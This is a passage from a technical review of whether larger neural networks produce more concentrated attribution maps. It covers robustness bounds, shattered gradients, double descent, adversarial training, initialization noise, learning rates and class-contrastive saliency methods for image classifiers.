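$$p(y \mid s, d) = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(d)}{\sum_j p(s \mid j)\,p(d)} = \frac{p(s \mid y)}{\sum_j p(s \mid j)} .$$

The distractor cancels, and the derivative with respect to every background pixel is zero. If larger networks come closer to this ideal, their maps should assign less attribution to the background.

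However, a network can match the ideal classifier on every realistic image and still have a very different gradient. Suppose images have two pixels and the second is always 0. The functions $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_1 + 100x_2$ give the same output for every image, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$. The map for $g$ puts 99% of the attribution on a pixel that never varies. Both functions have the same accuracy, and a larger network can represent either one.

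Srinivas and colleagues address this by defining the ideal classifier on slightly perturbed images as well as real ones. They also prove that, for very small random noise, a network's gradient points along the directions of variation among real images if and only if the network is relatively insensitive to changes in other directions. Their experiments support this for networks trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks, but size alone may not give a network this property.

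The ideal map may also be broad. Srinivas and colleagues note that when a dataset has many varied classes, the background is often informative too, so there may be no distractor. On ImageNet, for example, water is evidence for a boat and against a bus. A network closer to the ideal might therefore spread its attribution over more of the image.

### Why larger networks can be smoother

Two well-known theories about how gradients change with network size seem at first to conflict. One links more parameters to smoother functions, and the other links more layers to noisier gradients.

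The first comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For the networks in question, this is the length of the longest gradient anywhere in the input space. If a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the fit,

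$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this lower limit. A network needs about $n$ parameters to fit the data at all, but about $nd$ to fit it smoothly.

The proof starts with a single function of Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function is therefore unlikely to match a mixture of labels, and its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this condition gives the bound $L \ge \sqrt{nd/p}$, up to the approximations above.

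Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the images in MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. Fitting them smoothly would then require roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks trained to resist attacks did well with between 200,000 and 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, but their estimate is much closer to the experimental range than the 60,000 parameters predicted by the rule of one per example.

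The bound assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry the bound is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so it no longer rises with the dimension. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a follow-up on classifiers, explains that isoperimetry keeps the bound informative for functions that aren't already very smooth.

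Even where the conditions hold, the theorem only allows large networks to be smooth, so a network with a billion parameters can still have enormous gradients. The theorem also concerns the largest gradient, whereas researchers make attribution maps for ordinary images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so we can infer almost nothing from the bound about the gradient on a typical photograph.

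### Why deeper networks can have noisier gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compared a network's gradients at different inputs. In a plain network with one hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually as the input changes. In a plain network with 24 layers, it varies like white noise.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) proves that with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. A 100-layer network of this kind has a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's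 contribution is multiplied by 0.1.

These results apply before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to diminish as the network learns. The table compares the two theories.

| | Bubeck and Sellke | Balduzzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of size | Parameters | Layers |
| Networks covered | Any that closely fit noisy data | Networks with random starting weights |
| Property of the gradient | Greatest length anywhere | Similarity between different inputs |
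| Effect of greater size | The minimum possible value falls | Similarity falls, very quickly without skip connections |

The theories are compatible because the length of a gradient and its similarity to other gradients can change independently. In the plain networks that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, the typical gradient had the same length at every depth, while the correlation between gradients fell sharply as depth increased.

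Shattering is also different from a loss of concentration. In a simple demonstration of shattering, the input is a single number, so an attribution map would have only one entry. For a photograph, if every pixel's derivative were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the map's Gini index would be about 0.41, however large the gradient is and however abruptly it changes between photographs.

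### A smaller gradient isn't a more concentrated one

Dividing every derivative by ten makes a network less sensitive but leaves the Gini index of its map unchanged. Two gradients can also have the same length but differ in concentration. For example, $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ both have length 4, but the first is uniform and the second is concentrated on one pixel.

Smoothness can even favour broader maps. Suppose four pixels all equal the label, which is +1 or −1, and a fifth is always 0. A network could copy the first pixel, which gives the gradient $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ with length 1, or average the four informative pixels, which gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$ with length ½. Both functions fit the data perfectly. The average is the smoothest linear function that does so, but its map is more diffuse.

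In this example, a preference for smoothness removes attribution from the useless pixel but spreads it over all the useful ones. If larger networks learn smoother functions, their maps might therefore match the informative regions better without becoming more concentrated. In photographs, where many pixels carry overlapping evidence, a larger network's map could easily be broader than a smaller one's.

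### Gradients in networks of different widths

Experiments on trained networks can show whether larger ones are smoother. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers of many widths on small photographs, sometimes with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. They measured how strongly each network responded to small changes in its input, averaged over the training images. This average is closer to what attribution maps measure than the largest gradient at any input is.

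Sensitivity rose with width until the network was just large enough to classify every training image correctly, then fell as width increased further. Errors on new images followed the same pattern, which researchers call double descent. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes an earlier explanation, in which networks of intermediate size become less smooth in order to fit the data, while larger ones are flexible enough to fit it smoothly. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks.

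These studies isolate the effect of width unusually well because the networks within each family differ in little else. They confirm that adding parameters can change the learned function, but not always in the same direction. Larger networks are smoother only beyond a certain size, which depends on the task because networks need more parameters to fit noisier labels.

Khromov and Singh also found that very wide networks fit random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. When labels are completely random, no part of an image is informative, so the wider networks can't have become smoother by separating evidence from background. Greater smoothness in a large network therefore doesn't show that the second step of the capacity argument has occurred.

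None of these double-descent results includes a Gini index or attribution entropy. No study seems to vary a capacity measure, such as VC dimension or the maximum number of linear regions, and compare it directly with the concentration of attribution maps. The closest substitutes rely on parameter count. Kelly and colleagues found smaller pixel sets in larger models, but those models also differed in pretraining. In Suwal and colleagues' pruning experiment, light pruning made the maps more concentrated, but heavy pruning made the Integrated Gradients maps noisier.

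*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) studies agents that learn to play video games from screen images, measuring how sparse their saliency maps are and how fully their networks use their capacity. It compares Impala, a standard convolutional network, with Impoola, which averages each feature map before the final layers. At higher screen resolutions, Impoola's maps became more concentrated, while Impala's maps for choosing actions stayed diffuse on new game levels.

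Parameter count can't explain this difference. Impala gains parameters as the resolution rises because its final layers need a weight for every position in the feature maps. Impoola's averaging keeps its size constant. The paper suggests that small objects become easier to locate at higher resolution, but only if the architecture can process the extra detail.

### Does the map show what the network ignores?

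The last step of the capacity argument relies on the assumption that attribution maps show which parts of the input a network has stopped using. Mehrpanah and colleagues linked a network's architecture to the graininess of its gradient maps. They measured graininess by "expected frequency", which is high when scores change sharply between neighbouring pixels. They proved an approximate relationship between sharp changes in a network's function and fine-grained variation in its gradient map.

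In one experiment, smoothing the ReLU cut the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202 on the paper's scale. But depth had little effect. If greater capacity made gradient maps less grainy, we might have expected the deeper networks to produce less grainy ones.

Expected frequency and the Gini index measure very different properties of a map. The researchers replaced each score with its rank before computing expected frequency, so making the brightest pixels ten times brighter doesn't change it, although that would raise the Gini index. Moving the pixels around changes expected frequency but not the Gini index, so a map can look much cleaner without becoming any more concentrated.

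Many attribution methods produce cleaner maps by smoothing, which makes the maps less faithful because they in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues defined the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the network's gradients and the substitute's. Because the substitute is usually implicit, they estimated the gap from the change in expected frequency.

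| Method | ResNet-50, frequency | ResNet-50, gap | ViT-B/16, frequency | ViT-B/16, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM had by far the largest gap for both networks, but it reduced the frequency by about half for ResNet-50 and by less than a fifth for the transformer. The same method can therefore alter two networks' maps by very different amounts. If a larger network's Grad-CAM map looks sharper than a smaller one's, the difference may come from Grad-CAM's smoothing rather than from what the larger network ignores.

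A small estimated gap doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful, because the gap doesn't depend on where a pattern appears. Moving all the attribution from a lung to an empty corner of an X-ray could leave the gap at zero.

Adding noise to different parts of an image and measuring the network's accuracy directly tests whether it relies on those parts. *ConwayNet* (2026) runs this test on handwritten-digit classifiers with lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units suppress one another. In a convolutional network, lateral inhibition reduced the share of saliency on the distant background from 13% to 1%. With noise in that area, the network was still 98.2% accurate, compared with 86.2% for the version without inhibition. The cleaner map reflected a network that had stopped responding to the background, but the cause was a design change, not greater size.

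A fully connected network with the same mechanism also had saliency maps that favoured the digit, but it relied more on the background. Its accuracy was 79.8% with noise in the background and 85.3% with noise in the same number of digit pixels. The saliency came entirely from the gates that control the inhibition, so the maps showed the mechanism's built-in sensitivity rather than the pixels that mattered most to accuracy.

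## What else makes maps concentrate when size is fixed?

Two networks with the same architecture have the same expressive capacity, so if one gives more concentrated maps than the other, capacity can't be the reason. Such differences occur even in a linear model with two weights.

### Two inputs, two perfect fits

Suppose a model has to predict a number $y$ from the inputs $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = y/2$. It computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so it fits perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2/2 = 1$. Infinitely many pairs of weights meet this condition, and the training method determines which one we get.

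If training selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares (an L2 preference), the result is $(0.8, 0.4)$. If it selects the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values (an L1 preference), the result is $(1, 0)$, which sums to 1, compared with 1.2 for the L2 solution. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each input its weight times its value. The L2 solution splits the attribution 80 to 20, while the L1 solution puts all of it on the first input. The Gini index is 0.30 for the L2 solution and 0.50, the maximum for two inputs, for the L1 solution.

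Both models have two parameters, the same capacity and no errors. The L1 map isn't more correct, because the second input determines $y$ just as well as the first.

Training can introduce such a preference even when no one adds it deliberately. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the L2 solution here because every training example pushes the weights along the direction $(1, \tfrac12)$.

### Training against an attacker

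Adversarial training is the best-studied way to make maps more concentrated without changing the architecture. For each training image, it searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The search can usually change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and researchers call a search with this limit an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

For a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, Chalasani and colleagues show that the loss under the worst such change is

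$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,(w \cdot x)\big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so each weight adds to the damage in proportion to its size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can shift the output of the $(0.8, 0.4)$ model by 0.12, but that of the $(1, 0)$ model by only 0.10. Adversarial training therefore favours the model with the concentrated map.

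The result reverses if the attacker's limit applies to the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2} \le 0.1$. The model that spreads its attribution is then safer, because its largest possible shift is 0.089, compared with 0.10 for the other model.

Chalasani and colleagues also analysed a single step of adversarial training. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its association with the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$, the step shrinks the feature's weight on average. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights.

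They then tested whether the effect extends to deeper networks. The table shows how much adversarial training and an explicit L1 penalty on the weights each raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps, compared with ordinary training. The image classifiers were convolutional networks, and the models for the tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase, were logistic regressions.

| Dataset | Adversarial: rise in Gini | Adversarial: accuracy lost | L1 penalty: rise in Gini | L1 penalty: accuracy lost |
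|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

For the logistic regressions, the two methods did about equally well, as expected from the formula. For the image classifiers, the L1 penalty was much less effective. In a logistic regression, each weight belongs to one input, so a zero weight removes that input from the map. A deep network can have many zero weights and still connect every pixel to the output. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that in deep networks, concentrated attribution doesn't necessarily come from sparse weights. This also makes it less surprising that heavy pruning doesn't reliably concentrate maps.

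### A theorem for one hidden layer

Chalasani and colleagues' theory covers only linear classifiers. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They studied networks that minimise

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\,V_\varepsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda\,R(\theta).$$

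Here $V_\varepsilon(f)$ is how far, on average, an attacker can push the output towards the wrong class per unit of $\varepsilon$. $R(\theta)$ is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, an attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves the output by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The second term therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the gradient saliency map, not on the weights.

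The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples, $n$, and the number of hidden units, $m$, both go to infinity. Meanwhile $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero, with $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaching a positive constant $\alpha$. They must shrink slowly enough that $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ and $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$ also go to zero. For example, $m = n$ and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ would do. Then, with probability 1, some subsequence of the minimising networks converges to a function that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

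$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, p(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here $p$ is the data density, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed for an infinitely wide network to represent $f$.

This matters for the capacity argument because the width grows without limit, so these networks can approximate functions with either diffuse or concentrated gradients. Adversarial training selects between functions that are equally good at the task, much as the L1 preference selects between $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(1, 0)$.

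The theorem assumes two classes, a bounded set of possible inputs, and continuous class densities whose sum is positive everywhere in that set. It also assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate, that constant classifiers do worse than the best classifier, and that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest loss. Positive density everywhere is a strong assumption for photographs, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. The result concerns networks that minimise the objective or come very close, and doesn't show that training finds them. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

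The theorem proves that training minimises an L1 penalty plus a second term. This also doesn't quite prove that the maps are sparse, because L1 penalties usually, but not always, produce zeros. For a linear function, the sum becomes $\lVert w\rVert_1 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_2$. In the two-input example, the solution stays at $(1, 0)$ while $\alpha$ is at most 1. With a larger $\alpha$, the second input regains some attribution.

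Lunk and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane. Both labels are equally likely in the central square, so the data don't favour any boundary there. Adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced boundaries largely parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended mostly on one input at a time. Training with attacks limited by overall length produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

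For photographs, they report several measures, and some of them can't show concentration. One is the total size of the gradient, and another is the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold. Both improve when the whole gradient merely shrinks. The more useful measure is Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale:

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt d - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all $d$ scores have equal size and 1 when only one score is nonzero. The 16-pixel maps A and B would both get 0.67, since this measure also ignores position.

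Adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity in networks with 4,096 hidden units that distinguished frogs from ships. Sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, compared with 0.20 after standard adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. Sparsity also rose with attack strength for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although the theorem doesn't cover networks this deep. Very few derivatives were exactly zero, but far more were close to zero.

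The most convincing evidence is a control experiment on the ResNet-18. Training against attacks limited by overall length changed the total size of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity barely changed, falling slightly as the attacks got stronger. So robustness in general doesn't seem to concentrate the maps. The effect depends on an attacker who can change every pixel at once, as the theory predicts.

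### Nearly the same Gini index, different maps

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a much larger network, the ViT-L/14 image encoder from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The four adversarially trained versions were made by two methods (TeCoA and FARE) at two attack strengths each.

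They wanted to know which encoder best matches human brain activity. For each encoder, they trained a linear model that takes a brain scan of someone looking at a picture and predicts the encoder's output for that picture. They then covered small parts of the picture and recorded how much the match between the predicted and actual outputs worsened, so their maps explain this match rather than a classification. The table gives the averages for one participant, with entropy as a fraction of its maximum.

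| Encoder | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.991 | 0.233 |
| TeCoA, weaker attacks | 0.989 | 0.236 |
| TeCoA, stronger attacks | 0.988 | 0.247 |
| FARE, weaker attacks | 0.989 | 0.252 |
| FARE, stronger attacks | 0.987 | 0.265 |

These differences are small, and for another participant the weaker TeCoA version had a slightly lower Gini index than standard CLIP. But the maps looked quite different. The robust encoders' maps tended to form patches over objects, while standard CLIP's were more spread out. The brightest 1% of pixels in standard CLIP's maps hardly overlapped with those in any robust version's maps.

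The gap in concentration appeared when Bok and colleagues made the maps coarser by dividing them into blocks and keeping only the highest score in each. As the blocks got larger, entropy fell for the robust encoders but stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP. Averaging the scores in each block instead gave the same contrast, and the Gini index showed a similar pattern.

The 16-pixel maps A and B also have equal entropy at full resolution but different entropy after pooling by quarter. A comparison of small and large networks could miss a real difference if it measured concentration only at full resolution.

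### Different random starts

Even networks with the same architecture, data and training recipe can produce very different maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies each of VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. For each test image, they averaged the 30 maps and divided the size of this average by the size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means the variation between copies is larger than the pattern they share.

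For gradient saliency, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, so most of what one map showed was specific to that copy of the network. Integrated Gradients had slightly higher ratios, from 0.58 to 0.74. Grad-CAM on the last layers was the most stable method, with ratios from 0.82 to 3.17. Fixing the starting weights of a ResNet-18, so that only the rest of the training varied, raised the gradient saliency ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83.

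The ratio also depended on network size, rising with width and falling with depth in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing. But it measures agreement between networks, not concentration, so this result doesn't show that wider networks give cleaner maps. If four networks each put all their attribution on a different one of four pixels, every map is as concentrated as possible, yet the ratio is only 0.58. Four identical uniform maps would have no variation between networks, even though uniform maps are the least concentrated possible.

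A difference between one small and one large network could therefore be due to chance rather than size. Woerl and colleagues didn't measure how much the Gini index varies between copies. The index may vary less than the highlighted locations do, since the copies' maps can be similarly concentrated in different places.

### Learning rate and training data

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, while keeping the architecture fixed. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, they report that networks trained with higher rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had Integrated Gradients maps with lower entropy and less attribution on the background. They found similar effects in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

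They also built images that paired a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. The digit matched the photograph's class in 90% of the training images, so networks could use it as a shortcut, but it didn't help predict the class in the test images. Networks trained with a high learning rate were more likely to focus on the photograph than on the digit.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that this happens because large steps quickly make a network very confident. Early in training the network relies on the shortcut, so it is confidently wrong about the few images where the shortcut fails. Those images dominate the loss, and the updates push the network away from the shortcut. In their experiments, the peak share of the loss from these images correlated strongly with accuracy on the unbiased test set.

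The paper treats low entropy as a sign that a network ignores backgrounds and textures, which isn't always right. A network that relied only on the digit could also have a very concentrated map. Accuracy also rose with the learning rate, so the sharper maps may partly reflect better classifiers.

The amount of training data also matters, though the evidence again concerns agreement between maps rather than concentration. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, divided datasets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate parts, trained a network on each part and compared the networks' maps on the same test images. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between maps fell from 0.37 with two parts to 0.28 with sixteen. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it fell from 0.12 to 0.03. Agreement also declined for vision transformers.

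The networks' labels matched more closely than their maps did. Choi and Farnia argue, citing a mathematical bound, that reliable gradient maps need more training data than accurate predictions do. Given what Woerl and colleagues found, some of the differences would presumably remain even if the training sets were identical. The experiment also doesn't show whether more data makes each map more concentrated.

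### A sharper map of an unchanged network

A map can also change when the network doesn't. Most attribution methods explain the raw score of a single class, so they highlight anything that raises that score, including things that raise the scores of other classes just as much. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, compare the classes instead:

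1. Compute an attribution map $H_c$ for each class $c$ in a chosen set and put the maps on a common scale.
2. At each pixel, turn the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$M_c = \frac{e^{H_c/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{H_k/0.1}}.$$

3. Multiply each class's map by its shares, and set a pixel to zero unless its share is at least slightly above an equal split.

Suppose we compare "zebra" with "bison" on a picture with two parts, stripes and grass. The stripes score 0.8 for zebra and 0.2 for bison, and the grass scores 0.5 for both. Before the comparison, the stripes have 62% of the zebra attribution. Zebra's share of the stripes is 0.998, so their score barely changes. Its share of the grass is exactly one half, so the grass score drops to zero and the stripes end up with 100% of the attribution.

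Walter and colleagues tested the method on grids of four ImageNet photographs, where a map for one photograph's class should fall in that photograph's quarter. With a ResNet-50, the share of attribution in the right quarter rose from 72% to 91% for Grad-CAM and from 42% to 58% for Integrated Gradients. For guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, it rose from 35% to 89%. Gains were much smaller on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where Grad-CAM's share rose from 15% to 18%. The revised version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reports up to twofold improvements across 18 attribution methods and seven architectures.

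These scores measure localisation, but the third step would usually raise the Gini index too, because it adds zeros. The result depends on which classes are compared. Comparing a zebra with a horse should leave little besides the stripes, whereas comparing it with a teapot might leave the whole animal.

Explaining a probability instead of a raw score involves a similar comparison. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is $p_1p_2(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the raw scores. Anything that affects both scores equally cancels. Two studies of the same network could therefore report different concentrations only because one explained scores and the other probabilities.

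### What a size comparison must hold fixed

Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the image classifiers' maps by 0.06 to 0.08 without adding a parameter. A similar gap between a small and a large network could therefore come entirely from a difference in training. To attribute the gap to size, researchers have to train both networks with the same objective, including any attacks and penalties, and on the same data. The pretraining data must match too, since Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining could improve or worsen localisation.

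The learning rate is harder to control. A rate that suits a small network may be too high or too low for a large one, so using the same rate for both isn't necessarily fair. It is safer to train each size at several rates and check whether the difference in concentration persists, especially between networks of similar accuracy. Each setting also needs several random starts, so that researchers can compare the difference between sizes with the difference between runs of the same network.

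When comparing maps from two networks, researchers should use the same images, the same attribution method, the same kind of output to explain, and the same comparison classes if the method uses any. They should also measure concentration on a common grid at more than one scale, since the CLIP encoders looked almost equally concentrated at full resolution.
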